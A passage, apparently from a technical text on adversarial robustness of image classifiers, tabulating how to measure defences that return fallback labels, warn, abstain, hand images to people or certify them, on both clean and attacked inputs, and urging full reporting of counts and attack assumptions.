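| Returns a fallback label without a signal | Error rate among all labels, and share of right labels without a guarantee | Certified accuracy, and accuracy under an attack that targets the defence |
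| Adds a warning | Share without a warning, silent accuracy and false alert ratio | Certified ratio and defence success ratio |
| Abstains | Abstention rate, and error rate among the answers | Largest share of abstentions an attacker can force, and share of wrong answers |
| Hands the image over | Share handed over, and accuracy of the fallback with the display that people will use | Largest share an attacker can send, and accuracy of the fallback on those images |
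| Certifies images on arrival | Share certified, and error rate among certified labels | Share that keeps both the right label and the certificate |
| Approves labels with a calibrated estimate | Share approved, and error rate among approved labels | Rate of false approvals among approved labels, for each class |

Each figure needs its denominator, the number of images tested, and the attack it assumes. For defences that warn, researchers could publish the counts for all eight cases, once for unattacked images and once for attacked ones. An operator could then calculate the risk for the share of attacked images they expect in use, which a single published percentage would not allow.
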